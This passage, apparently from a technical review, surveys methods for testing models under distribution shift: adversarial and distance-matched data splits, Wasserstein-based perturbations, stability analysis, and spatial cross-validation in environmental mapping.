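An independent re-run found smaller and less consistent effects. The blog post *Your train-test split may be doing you a disservice* (ljvmiranda921, 2022) tested a program that finds names of people, places and organisations in text. Switching from the standard split to an adversarial one lowered the program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.87 to 0.81 on a Wikipedia dataset, from 0.46 to 0.31 on a dataset of unusual names, and from 0.86 to 0.85 on news. Splitting by grammatical features, such as gender, lowered the scores at least as much, to 0.73, 0.31 and 0.71.

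The adversarial test set for news contained many sports scores, dates and sums of money. The blogger suggests that the search used word counts as features and so split the texts by word frequency. ljvmiranda921's code library *vs-split* (2022) accepts either word counts or embeddings, and the choice changes which texts are held out.

### Do the results refute covariate shift?

Some researchers correct for an unrepresentative dataset by giving more weight to the kinds of example that will be common in use. This practice assumes that new data are only a re-weighting of the old, which Søgaard and colleagues call the covariate shift hypothesis. They conclude that their results refute it. They reason that if the hypothesis were true, the worst part of the old data should be at least as hard as the new data, but on four tasks they found that the new data were harder.

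The procedure finds neither the farthest test set nor the hardest, which weakens the argument. If a model gets 5% of a dataset wrong, it scores zero on a test set made up of only those examples. Some re-weighting of the old data is therefore as hard as any new sample, so comparing scores cannot rule out re-weighting.

Even if re-weighting did fail, the shift could still be a covariate shift in the usual sense. New books may contain kinds of sentences that the old books lack, and no weighting of the old sentences can produce them, even though the rule for labelling a sentence is the same.

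The paper's study of changes over time gives more direct evidence. Søgaard and colleagues trained one headline generator on news from 1994–1998 and another on a similar amount of news from 1999–2003, then tested both on news from 2004. They used ROUGE-2, which measures how many word pairs a generated headline shares with the real one. The generator trained on older news scored 0.161 and the one trained on newer news scored 0.208, while copying the input sentence scored 0.110. The older generator's advantage over copying was therefore about half that of the newer one. One cause was that headline writers increasingly wrote "US" instead of "U.S.", which changed the right headline for the same sentence. Re-weighting the inputs cannot correct this kind of change in P(y | x).

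### Tests on splitting words into morphemes

Later studies tried adversarial splits on morphological segmentation, which divides words into meaningful parts, such as "modeling" into "model" and "ing". Liu and Prud'hommeaux (2022), in *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation*, studied eleven languages with little data. For each language, they drew 50 datasets at each of several sizes, from 500 words up to 4,000 where the language had enough. They split each dataset five times, using 60% of the words for training and 40% for testing.

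They scored adversarial splits for only two languages. The paper names these as Persian and Russian but gives results for Zulu and Russian. The average F1 score (out of 100) was lower on adversarial splits than on random splits, by 17.85 points for Zulu and 6.75 points for Russian.

Liu and Prud'hommeaux also tested the models trained on both kinds of split on the same new words. The average gap was then at most about 7 points, and that large only for small datasets. So most of the drop for Zulu came from harder test words, and the rest came from training without the region the split held out.

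To check that adversarial splits were possible in all the languages, they compared the adversarial test sets with the random ones and found that the two usually shared about half their words or fewer. This is weak evidence, because a test set containing 40% of the words shares, on average, 40% of its words with a random test set of the same size, so an overlap near 50% does not show that the adversarial sets were unusual. Computing the Wasserstein distance for each split would have shown whether adversarial splits were possible in all the languages.

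Distance-based splitting was more practical than a simple rule in one respect, because a nearest-neighbour search can always return the number of test examples requested. Liu and Prud'hommeaux tried the rule of putting all the words with many morphemes in the test set, but for most datasets no cut-off gave one of the right size.

For the random splits, they also measured the Wasserstein distance between training and test words on a single feature, the number of morphemes per word. Scores were significantly lower at greater distances in five of the eleven languages. The share of test morphemes that also occurred in training had a significant effect on scores in ten.

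*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (Liu and Dorr, 2024) reports a larger comparison with 19 languages and four models. Liu and Dorr first set aside between 10% and 50% of each language's words as a "new" sample. They split the remaining words 9 to 1 into a training set and an evaluation set, either at random or by maximising the Wasserstein distance between the morphemes in the two sets. They then checked how well the score on the evaluation set predicted the score on the new sample.

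When the new sample was also random, random splits predicted its score almost exactly. The best model had an average F1 of 0.80 on both the test part and the new sample. This is expected in theory, because the training part, the test part and the new sample then all come from the same distribution. Adversarial splits gave estimates that were 0.03 to 0.08 too low.

The more informative test used new samples that Liu and Dorr had chosen adversarially:

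| Model | Random split: evaluation set | Random split: new sample | Adversarial split: evaluation set | Adversarial split: new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional random field | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Small transformer | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| LSTM | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Transformer | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

The random splits now overestimated the score by 0.15 on average, and the adversarial splits by 0.09. But the models trained on random splits did better on the new sample, which is why Liu and Dorr generally favour random splits. Random splits also preserved the ranking of the four models slightly more often, in 78.7% of cases rather than 75.8%.

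A developer could, however, estimate performance from an adversarial split and then train the final model on a random split or on all the data. In the table, the adversarial evaluation scores (0.67, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.44) are within 0.03 of the scores that models trained on random splits achieved on the new sample (0.65, 0.52, 0.52 and 0.41). They match so closely partly because the same kind of procedure created both shifts, and a real shift could be larger or smaller.

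### Setting the distance by mixing

Adversarial splits increase the distance, but the evaluator cannot set it to a chosen value. The evaluator chooses the size of the test set and the features, and the data and the random centre then determine the distance. The evaluator also cannot set the distance when holding out whole clusters of similar examples (splytters' *API reference* documents several such methods) or when matching the split to the conditions of use, such as by holding out one hospital.

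One option is to search for a split at the desired distance. *Stratify or Die*, a study of image segmentation, uses a genetic algorithm to minimize the Wasserstein distance between the parts of a dataset. A similar search could aim for a chosen distance, such as 5, as long as it doesn't exceed the largest distance the dataset allows.

A simpler way is to mix two sources. Let P be the training distribution and Q a distribution far from it. Draw a share a of the test set from Q and the rest from P, so that the test distribution is T = (1 − a)P + aQ. The dual form of W1 then gives the distance exactly. For any function f,

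$$\mathbb{E}_T f - \mathbb{E}_P f = (1-a)\,\mathbb{E}_P f + a\,\mathbb{E}_Q f - \mathbb{E}_P f = a\,\big(\mathbb{E}_Q f - \mathbb{E}_P f\big)$$

W1 is the largest such difference over functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The factor a does not depend on f, so the same function is best on both sides, and

$$W_1(P, T) = a\, W_1(P, Q)$$

To turn P into the mixture, a share 1 − a of the mass stays in place and a share a moves from P to Q. The dual form shows that no other plan moves the mass a shorter average distance. To put the test set at a distance r from the training distribution, the evaluator sets a = r / W1(P, Q), for any r up to W1(P, Q).

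In the first worked example, the training points were 0, 1 and 2, the far points were 1, 2 and 6, and W1 was 2. For a target distance of 0.5, a is therefore 0.25. A test set of twelve points then has nine from P (three each of 0, 1 and 2) and three from Q (1, 2 and 6), which gives three 0s, four 1s, four 2s and one 6. The cumulative shares of the training and test points differ by 1/12 everywhere from 0 to 6, so W1 is 6 × 1/12 = 0.5, as intended.

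The far source can come from the same dataset. The evaluator holds out a distant region with an adversarial split, sets aside a random part of the remaining data, and trains on the rest. The test set then mixes the two held-out parts in the desired proportion.

The rule depends on several assumptions:

- **The order is 1.** For W2, the rule gives only an upper limit, √a × W2(P, Q). If P is split equally between 0 and 1, Q equally between 2 and 3, and a is 0.5, W2 is 1.22 and the limit is 1.41. W-infinity may not shrink at all. If P is at 0 and Q is at 10, it is 10 for every a above zero.
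- **The near part really comes from P.** It must consist of held-out examples drawn at random from the training distribution.
- **There is one far source.** Two sources can cancel out. If P is split equally between −1 and 1, a source at −1 and a source at 1 are each at distance 1 from P, but an equal mixture of them is P itself.
- **W1(P, Q) is known.** The evaluator usually has to estimate it from samples, and any error carries over to a. The rule also describes distributions, so the empirical distance of a finite test set will differ somewhat from r.

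Mixing controls the distance, but testing a model on the mixture adds little to testing it on the two sources separately. If a model is right on 90% of examples from P and 60% of those from Q, an evaluator can calculate its expected accuracy at a = 0.25 without building the mixed set: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5%. As a rises from 0 to 1, expected accuracy falls linearly from 90% to 60%. A mixed test set contains ordinary examples and very distant ones, so it cannot show how the model handles examples that are each a moderate distance away.

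## How can the data themselves be changed by a controlled amount?

A test set built by splitting or mixing contains only examples that someone has already collected. An evaluator can also alter the examples, for instance by adding five years to every age in a table or slightly brightening every photograph. Unlike mixing, altering them can put all the test examples a moderate distance from the training data.

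In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes, 2026), the evaluator picks a feature to change, such as age, and chooses a new mean for it. The method then finds the distribution with that mean that is nearest to the original data in W2. The evaluator does not set the distance directly, because it results from the chosen mean.

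### The nearest distribution with a chosen mean

Let P be the distribution of the original data, Φ(x) the value of the feature for example x, and t the chosen mean. The problem is

$$\min_Q \; W_2^2(P,Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,\Phi(z) = t$$

Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes prove that the solution moves each example x to

$$T_\lambda(x) = \arg\min_z \left\{ \|z-x\|^2 - \lambda\,\Phi(z) \right\}$$

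where λ is the number that makes the mean of Φ equal t after the move. It works like a price. Moving an example costs the squared distance and earns λ for each unit of the feature gained. The price is the same for every example, and the evaluator adjusts it until the mean reaches t.

For any transport plan from P to a distribution whose mean feature is t, the mean squared distance equals the mean of ‖z − x‖² − λΦ(z), plus λt. The map T_λ minimizes ‖z − x‖² − λΦ(z) for each example separately, and λt is the same for every such plan, so no other distribution with mean feature t is nearer to P.

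If the feature is a single column of a table, minimising (z₁ − x₁)² − λz₁ gives z₁ = x₁ + λ/2 and leaves the other columns unchanged. Every example moves by the same amount, t − m, where m is the old mean, so W2 = |t − m|. To put the data at distance 5, the evaluator raises or lowers every value in the column by 5.

The even shift is the only solution because the method uses W2. Adding one year to everyone's age and adding 100 years to one person in 100 both raise the mean age by one year and give a W1 of 1, but W2 is 1 for the first change and 10 for the second.

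If Φ is an example's squared length, the solution multiplies every example by the same factor. Raising the root mean square length from 10 to 11 takes a factor of 1.1 and gives a W2 of 1. *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models* (2022) constrains quantiles instead of means, which lets an evaluator change the extremes of a feature. For data on a line, raising the 90th percentile from 10 to 12 moves the examples in the top 10% with values below 12 up to 12 and leaves the rest unchanged.

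When the mean is shifted, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of examples, because the formula replaces the search for the best matching. The evaluator also knows the exact distance between the original and shifted data.

### Brightness

For images, Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes use the average pixel value as the feature. Their solution adds the same constant s to every pixel of every image. An image with d values then moves by s√d, so W2 = s√d.

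A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has three values per pixel, or 3,072 in all. If the values run from 0 to 1, raising all of them by 0.1 gives

$$W_2 = 0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$$

The same change to colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have d = 150,528 values, gives a W2 of 38.8. Anyone who reports a pixel distance should therefore either include the image size or divide the distance by √d, which gives 0.1 in both cases.

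The formula holds only while the pixels stay within their range. A value of 0.95 cannot rise by 0.1, so Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes clip it to the maximum. Clipped images lie closer to the originals than the formula implies, and their average brightness falls short of the target.

### Tests on incomes and clothing

W2 depends on each feature's units, so Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes compare features using a stress level from −1 to 1. A level of −1 moves the mean to the feature's original 5th percentile, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 1 moves it to the original 95th percentile. They test 21 evenly spaced levels.

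Their first test used Adult Income, a dataset of 48,842 people in which the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained four types of model on 80% of the people and shifted the data for the other 20%. The share of people the models classed as high earners rose with mean age until about 50 and then fell. It also rose with years of education. Shifting either feature changed up to about 10% of the predictions.

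The second test used Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale images of clothing, each 28 × 28 pixels, in ten classes. A small neural network with 91% accuracy changed almost 20% of its predictions under the strongest brightening but few under darkening. Clipping may explain part of this difference, because the clothes appear on a black background, which cannot get darker but turns grey when brightened. If half of an image's pixels are black, subtracting 0.1 from the others moves the image by at most 1.98, while adding 0.1 to all 784 moves it by 2.8.

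Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes note that they cannot compute accuracy on shifted data, because the shifted examples have no true labels. Nobody knows whether a clerk of 30 would earn more than $50,000 at 45, so a changed prediction may well be correct. They can still check stability, meaning how many predictions stay the same.

This restriction is real for age but unnecessary for moderate changes in brightness, since a brighter sandal keeps its label. Even the stability figure limits the possible accuracy. If a network starts at 91% accuracy and changes 20% of its predictions, its new accuracy must be between 71% and 89%. But the results are easy to misread without the labels. The network answered "bag" much more often on brighter images, and Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes interpret this as an improvement, because the handles become clearer. Some of the extra answers could equally be other items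 that the network mistook for bags.

Shifted data can also make an unfair model look fair. Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes measured the ratio of the rate at which a model classed women as high earners to the rate for men. Raising everyone's capital gains brought this ratio closer to 1, although the model had not changed. For example, rates of 10% for women and 30% for men give a ratio of 0.33, but if the shift raises them to 80% and 90%, the ratio is 0.89. A developer who is allowed to choose the shift could therefore make an unfair model look fair to an auditor.

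Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes argue that minimising the Wasserstein distance keeps the altered population realistic, but this is doubtful for large shifts. If the mean age is 39 and the 95th percentile is 63, the highest stress level adds 24 years to everyone's age. A student of 18 becomes 42 with the same schooling and working hours, and a person of 80 becomes 104. A real older population would contain more retired people.

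They compared their method with reweighting, which raises the mean age by giving older people in the dataset more weight. Reweighting did not produce the peak in middle age that they consider more realistic. But it keeps real people with real combinations of features, so it may be the better model of an ageing population.

### The smallest change that does a given amount of harm

The evaluator can also start from an unacceptable level of loss, r, and compute the smallest change to the data that brings the model's loss to r, as Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) do in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*. The larger this change, the more stable the model.

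They allow two kinds of change. An example's inputs can move from x_i to z_i while its label y_i stays fixed, and its weight can change from 1 to w_i, as long as the average weight remains 1. For n examples, the cost to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\, \theta_1\, w_i\, \|z_i - x_i\|^2 + \theta_2\,( w_i \log w_i - w_i + 1 ) \Big]$$

subject to the condition that the weighted average loss is at least r. (An example can also split, so that only part of its mass moves.) The cost comes from *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023).

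The numbers θ₁ and θ₂ set how heavily moving and reweighting examples are penalized. If θ₁ is infinite, no example can move, and the total penalty is θ₂ times the KL divergence. If θ₂ is infinite, all weights stay at 1, and the total penalty is θ₁ times the squared W2 distance. This second case is the problem that Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes solve, with the model's loss as the feature. If both numbers are finite, a subpopulation shift and a change in the examples themselves can occur together.

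Suppose a model gets one of ten examples wrong, and the other nine would have to move by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 before the model got them wrong too. With both prices at 1, the evaluator looks for the cheapest way to raise the error rate from 10% to 30%:

- **Moving only.** The two nearest examples move by 1 and 2, which costs (1² + 2²)/10 = 0.5.
- **Reweighting only.** The wrong example triples in weight, which costs 0.154.
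- **Both.** The wrong example's share of the weight rises to 23%, and most of the nearest correct example moves until the model gets it wrong. This costs 0.141.

If θ₁, the penalty rate for moving points, falls to 0.1, the total penalty for moving alone is only 0.05, so the penalty rates determine which weakness the method finds. In a two-dimensional example with 200 points, Blanchet and colleagues raised a classifier's loss from 0.1 to 0.5. Reweighting alone put heavy weight on a few points near the boundary between the classes, and moving alone shifted many points a long way. With both penalty rates at 0.4, the changes were milder and more evenly spread.

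### Results on income, insurance and COVID-19

Blanchet and colleagues used California census data to predict people's income and whether they had public health insurance, and used records of 6,882 patients in Brazil to predict deaths from COVID-19. They compared three ways of training a small neural network: ordinary training, adversarial training (on inputs altered to increase the loss) and a method that gives extra weight to examples with high loss.

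On the income data, adversarial training and training with extra weights both gave more stable models than ordinary training. The adversarially trained network was more stable when moving data points counted for little in the distance, and the network trained with extra weights was more stable when reweighting them counted for little. The other two datasets showed a similar pattern. An evaluator therefore has to decide which kind of shift to expect before judging which model is more stable.

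Blanchet and colleagues also measured the stability of single features by changing only one feature in the examples until the error rate reached 40%. Both the income and the insurance models were notably sensitive to whether the data recorded a person as American Indian. The income network was right for 82% of people overall but only 72% in the racial group where it did worst. Adversarial training on the American Indian feature alone raised accuracy in the worst group more than adversarial training on all the racial features did.

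The COVID-19 models were very sensitive to age. One, a logistic regression, had high accuracy for patients under 40 and those 70 or over, but low macro F1 scores, which give deaths and survivals equal weight. It seems to have predicted survival for most young patients and death for most old ones, regardless of symptoms. Training a separate model for each age group substantially raised both groups' F1 scores.

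These findings suggest that the method can point to real weaknesses, but the ranking of features again depends on the units of each one.

In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) prefer fixing a tolerable error to fixing the size of a shift, because engineers can more easily choose an error level from what they know about the application. The resulting stability value, such as 0.141, still has to be compared with another model's value or with a real shift.

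### The worst shift may be one that never happens

Blanchet and colleagues let an optimiser choose the direction of the shift, as do methods that search for the highest loss within a Wasserstein ball. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, train a neural network to make the harmful shifts, so that it can turn new examples into worst-case ones. But the most harmful shift of a given size may be one that could never occur.

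*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) illustrates this with a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. In the paper's simulation, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones, so the order itself is evidence of disease. The model would perform worst if doctors tested every healthy patient and no sick ones, but no hospital would do this.

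Thams and colleagues object to limits based on f-divergences and to searches for the worst subpopulation, but their objection also applies to Wasserstein limits. If the distance depends only on whether a patient had a test, coded as 0 or 1, then reaching the absurd policy moves 73% of patients by 1, so W1 is 0.73. A limit of 0.2 would stop the search partway to that policy but would not direct it towards a more sensible one.

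Their remedy is to let the evaluator specify what can change. In the example, one parameter, δ₀, shifts the log-odds of being tested for all patients, and another, δ₁, adds a second shift for sick patients only. With δ₀ = 1 and δ₁ = 0, doctors test 50% of healthy patients and 88% of sick ones. With δ₀ = −1 and δ₁ = 0, they test 12% and 50%. Keeping δ₁ small rules out the absurd policy. In the simulation, a small increase in testing slightly improved the model's performance, and a decrease did more harm than an increase.

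These shifts only reweight the existing examples, so the true labels still apply and the evaluator can estimate the loss from the original data. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation. If age A is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and its mean rises by δ standard deviations, the expected loss ℓ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(\ell, A)}{\sigma}\,\delta + \frac{\operatorname{cov}\big(\ell, (A-\mu)^2\big)}{2\sigma^2}\,\delta^2$$

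The middle term is positive if the model's loss tends to be higher for older patients and the population gets older. With many parameters, the formula is still quadratic, and standard algorithms quickly find the worst combination within a limit.

They tested this on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 parameters for attributes such as baldness and lipstick. The worst shifts of size 2 lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, and one typical example lowered it more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. That shift raised the share of older women who are bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. A reader can judge whether each of these changes is likely, which is hard to do when a shift is given as a set of displaced points.

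The search covers only the changes the evaluator thought to include. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case loss may be misleadingly low if the parameters leave out an important change. Like any reweighting method, theirs also cannot represent new kinds of input.

A generative model can create altered inputs. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained one to redraw a medical image as if it came from a different scanner or a patient of the other sex, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. They then compared how a classifier's performance changed on the redrawn images with how it changed on real images from the other scanner or sex.

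For chest X-rays from a different scanner, the predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.93. Of five simple alterations, which included changes in brightness and contrast, the best was a change in sharpness, with a correlation of only 0.30. For patients of the other sex, the corresponding correlations were 0.85 and about 0.47. On mammograms, the redrawn images gave the right direction of change in 96% of cases but underestimated its size, and the correlation was 0.69.

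This is good evidence that a uniform change in brightness is a poor substitute for a change of scanner, though Stammel and colleagues tried each simple alteration at only one strength. Their generator also learned from images taken by the target scanners, so an evaluator needs images from a scanner to use the generator for it, but does not need diagnoses for those images.

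## How far away should the test data be?

Whether a test set at a distance of 3 is far from the training data depends on what the evaluator compares it with. If two random halves of the dataset are already 2.9 apart, a test set at 3 has barely shifted. If random halves are 0.1 apart and the data the model will be used on are 10 away, the same test set has shifted, but much less than the data in use. The main distances to compare it with are those between random splits, between past and later data, and between the training data and the data in use.

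### Random splits as the unit

In *MSAlign*, Krzakala, Melo and colleagues (2026) train models to identify molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. They compare several ways of splitting a public dataset of these spectra into training and test data. For each split, they compute the sliced Wasserstein distance, which combines the one-dimensional distances along many random directions (100 here). They divide this distance by the average for random splits, so random splits score 1 on average.

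A split that only prevents the same molecule from appearing in both the training and test data scored between 4.0 and 5.0, depending on the method for turning spectra and molecules into vectors. A split that keeps training and test molecules at least ten bond edits apart scored between 9.1 and 15.9. The highest scores, 15.1 to 18.4, came from a split based on ring structure.

These scores show that the stricter splits changed the distribution greatly, but not whether they changed it by the right amount. Krzakala and colleagues warn that strict splits may not reflect practical use. The scores also depend on dataset size. With 100 times as many examples, the sliced distance between random splits falls to roughly a tenth, while a real shift stays the same size, so its score rises almost tenfold. Evaluators should therefore compare scores only between samples of equal size.

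### Change over time

A developer with dated records can measure how far the data have moved from year to year. Suppose the W1 distance between one year's data and the next has never exceeded 1. If that remains true, the triangle inequality implies that the data three years from now will be at most 3 away from today's. A test set at distance 3 from today's data is then as far away as the data could move in three years.

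The real change may be much smaller, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, temperatures change a lot from winter to summer, but one winter is usually close to the next. Past distances also can't predict a sudden change, such as a hospital replacing its scanners.

### Matching the distances met in use

The most relevant reference is the data the model will be used on, and people who make environmental maps usually have most of it. For example, they might measure forest biomass at a few hundred places, train a model to predict it from climate and satellite data, and apply the model to the rest of the region. They have the climate and satellite data for the whole region and lack only the biomass at the places they didn't measure.

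Map-makers often estimate accuracy by cross-validation. They divide the measured points into k groups, called folds, and hold out each fold in turn to test a model trained on the others. But field teams tend to measure in clusters, for example near roads. With random folds, each held-out point has a close neighbour in the training data, while many places on the map have none for kilometres. Spatial folds, which hold out a whole area at a time, can instead put the held-out points too far from the training data.

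Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, propose k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching (kNNDM), which looks for folds with the right distances. Let G_use(r) be the share of map locations that have a training point within distance r, and G_cv(r) the share of held-out points that have a point from another fold within r. The method minimises

$$W = \int_0^\infty |G_{\text{cv}}(r) - G_{\text{use}}(r)|\, dr$$

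This is the formula for W1 on a line, applied to two lists of distances rather than to the data themselves. W is in kilometres or metres, and it is zero when the distances from the held-out points to their training data have the same distribution as the distances from the map's locations to theirs.

For example, suppose half of the map's locations are 2 km from the nearest training point and half are 6 km away. Random folds put every held-out point 1 km from its nearest training point, so W is 3. Large spatial blocks put every held-out point 10 km away, so W is 6. Folds that put half of the points at 2 km and half at 5 km have a W of 0.5, and the method picks them because their W is the smallest. Matching the average distance is not enough, because folds with every point at 4 km have the same average as the map but a W of 2.

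The algorithm works as follows:

1. Measure the distance from each training point to the nearest other training point, and from each map location to the nearest training point.
2. Use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the first distances tend to be shorter, which means that the training points are clustered. If the test finds no clustering, return random folds.
3. Otherwise, group the training points into q clusters by location, for up to 100 values of q between k and the number of points.
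4. For each q above k, merge the clusters into k folds, placing neighbouring clusters in different folds. A cluster with more than 1/k of the points stays whole.
5. Compute W for each set of folds and keep the one with the smallest value.

The number of clusters controls how far the test data lie from the training data. A few large clusters put held-out points far from the training data, while many small ones keep them almost as close as if the evaluator held out one point at a time.

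### Does a better match give a better accuracy estimate?

Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues tested the method on an invented variable calculated from climate data for the whole Iberian Peninsula, so they knew its true value everywhere. They drew 100 training locations in each of five patterns, ranging from regular to strongly clustered, and repeated this 100 times. For each of the 500 samples, they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and compared its true error over the whole map with the estimates from cross-validation.

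Random folds gave reliable estimates when the locations were random, but underestimated the error when they were clustered. Spatial folds overestimated the error in almost every case, and their estimates varied the most. kNNDM was reasonably accurate for all five patterns. It was also much faster than an earlier version that holds out one point at a time. With 4,000 clustered points, the computing time fell from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

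To test whether the match mattered, they kept all the candidate folds, including the poor ones, and added two extremely clustered patterns. Estimates tended to be less accurate when W was larger. W explained 66% of the variance in the gap between the estimated and true root mean square error, 73% for the mean absolute error, and 60% for R², the share of variance that the model explains.

These percentages are probably higher than an evaluator should expect in practice, because the extreme patterns widened the range of W. In a second simulation, with 5,000 points and forest biomass across Europe, W explained only 28%. kNNDM's estimates were also too optimistic there when the points were strongly clustered.

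The smallest W did not always give the best estimate. For strongly clustered points, two folds matched the distances best but overestimated the error, probably because each model trained on only about half of the data. Four or six folds gave better estimates despite a worse match.

### When matching distances is not enough

Later tests support matching but show that geographic distance is often the wrong thing to match. In a follow-up, *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) simulated biomass maps of part of the Amazon basin 100 times for each of four sampling designs. kNNDM gave reliable estimates for three of them. When the map covered a different region from the training points, kNNDM overestimated accuracy, as did random and spatial folds. Points within one region may not be far enough apart to reproduce the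 distances to another region. The researchers recommend reporting accuracy only for places whose climate and other inputs resemble the training data.

In *Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction Contests and Designing the Next*, Castruccio (2026) used the same principle to choose folds for 25 prediction methods. In one contest, the task was to predict land temperatures in areas that clouds had hidden from a satellite. Folds shaped like the clouds came closest to the right distances, but the cross-validation errors were a median of 21% lower than the errors on the test data. One likely reason is that the largest errors came from an unusually hot area under the clouds, which distances between locations cannot reveal. The cloud-shaped folds were more useful for comparing methods. Their ranking of the methods was similar to the ranking on the test data, whereas in an earlier set of runs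 the ranking from ordinary spatial blocks was negatively correlated with the test results.

A sample can also be unrepresentative in ways unrelated to distance. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) tested kNNDM in simulations where random folds underestimated the prediction error. kNNDM corrected this when the sample was clustered, but not when the sample came mostly from one end of an environmental gradient along which prediction became harder. An experimental version that matches distances between the models' inputs was biased in both cases.

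Brenning and Suesse prefer to give more weight to errors on held-out points whose environment and distance to the nearest training point are common on the map but rare in the sample. This nearly removed the bias in their main simulation. They were testing their own method, but Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*.

Zaytar and colleagues used five European regions where farmers declare the crop on every parcel, so the true performance of a crop map is known. They simulated field teams that follow a rule to label only some kinds of parcel, such as large ones or those in one pilot area. The table shows how much each method overestimated macro-F1 under the rule that did the most harm in each region. Negative numbers are underestimates.

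| Region | Random folds | kNNDM, geographic distance | kNNDM, distance between inputs | Weighted cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaucluse | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.140 | 0.067 |
| Goriška | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.144 | 0.058 |
| Bouches-du-Rhône | 0.111 | −0.035 | −0.080 | −0.032 |
| Hérault | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.110 | 0.010 |
| Osnabrück | 0.026 | 0.024 | −0.023 | 0.004 |

In Goriška and Hérault, the simulated teams favoured large parcels. kNNDM had little effect there because rearranging a sample of mostly large parcels into different folds cannot make small parcels common. Weighting helped because the sample still contained a few small parcels.

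Weighting fails when the sample contains almost nothing like the data the model will be used on. For a set of roadside photographs from Kenya, Zaytar and colleagues' corrected estimate of macro-F1 was 0.61, compared with 0.93 from random folds. But the weights were so uneven that the 2,478 labels were equivalent to only about 20 equally weighted ones, and the 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 0.82.

Even for maps, it remains unclear when to match geographic distances and when to match distances between inputs, according to a 2026 review by Nowosad, Bonannella and colleagues, *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning*. Outside mapping, there is often no geographic distance to use. A hospital with unlabelled images from a new scanner could measure how far each one is from its nearest training image, then choose held-out images whose nearest training images are similarly far away. The poor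 results from matching distances between inputs give the hospital a reason to check its match against some labelled images from the new scanner.

### Choosing a radius without data from use

When no data from use exist, the evaluator has to guess how large a shift to prepare for. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse this choice for models trained to keep their worst loss low across a Wasserstein ball of radius r. Their limit on the extra loss in use includes the term

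$$L \times \min_{P' :\, W_1(P, P') \le r} W_1(P', Q)$$

where P is the training distribution, Q is the distribution in use, P′ is any distribution in the ball and L is a Lipschitz constant. The minimum is the distance that remains between the ball and Q. If W1(P, Q) is 10 and r is 3, the remaining distance is 7, because a mixture of 70% P and 30% Q lies on the edge of the ball and is 7 from Q. Once r reaches 10, this term is zero. A second term grows with r, because protection against larger shifts makes the model more cautious. The best radius therefore depends on the size of the real shift, and Li and colleagues note that without any information about the shift it is hard to set the radius in a principled way.

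Statistical theory supplies formulas for the radius r, but many of them make it shrink to zero as the training sample grows, because they are meant to protect against the error of working from a finite sample. A hospital that collected ten times as many scans would get a smaller radius, even though its patients would be no less likely to change.

A developer can instead use the distance between known groups, which is a practical substitute. With data from five hospitals, the developer can measure how much hospitals differ by computing the distance from each hospital's data to the combined data of the other four. The largest of the five distances is a reasonable starting radius for a sixth hospital, but not a safe upper limit. Even if the new hospital is no more unusual than the rest, it has a one in six chance of being the farthest of the six.

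A developer with only one source can set a radius from the spread within it. *Learning to Select Source Domains* (2026) splits a sample of molecules from the training source into two halves and sets the radius from the distances between them. At the 95% quantile, the radius was about 0.32 for all three ways of splitting the data. The evaluator can then count how many new molecules fall within it. The radius applies to single molecules rather than whole distributions, and because it measures only the variation in the training data, it doesn't show how much new data will differ.

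Copying a radius from an earlier benchmark is risky even when the data are of the same kind. *Critical Mass* (Oga, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined the rule that training and test molecules must be at least ten bond edits apart. This rule sets a minimum distance between individual molecules, not a Wasserstein distance. To enforce it, developers link every pair of molecules fewer than ten edits apart and keep each linked group on one side of the split.

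The rule comes from work on a collection of about 29,000 molecules. In a collection of 227,690, so many molecules link others together that 95.5% of the collection forms a single group, which leaves at most 4.5% for testing. The same threshold also partly selects for size here, because ten edits change a small molecule far more than a large one. A molecule outside the main group is heavier than one inside it 88.1% of the time.

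If none of these references is available, the evaluator can report accuracy at several distances, or report the smallest shift that makes the loss unacceptable, as Blanchet and colleagues do. Someone still has to judge which distances are likely to occur when the model is used.

### When the training data are secret or too broad

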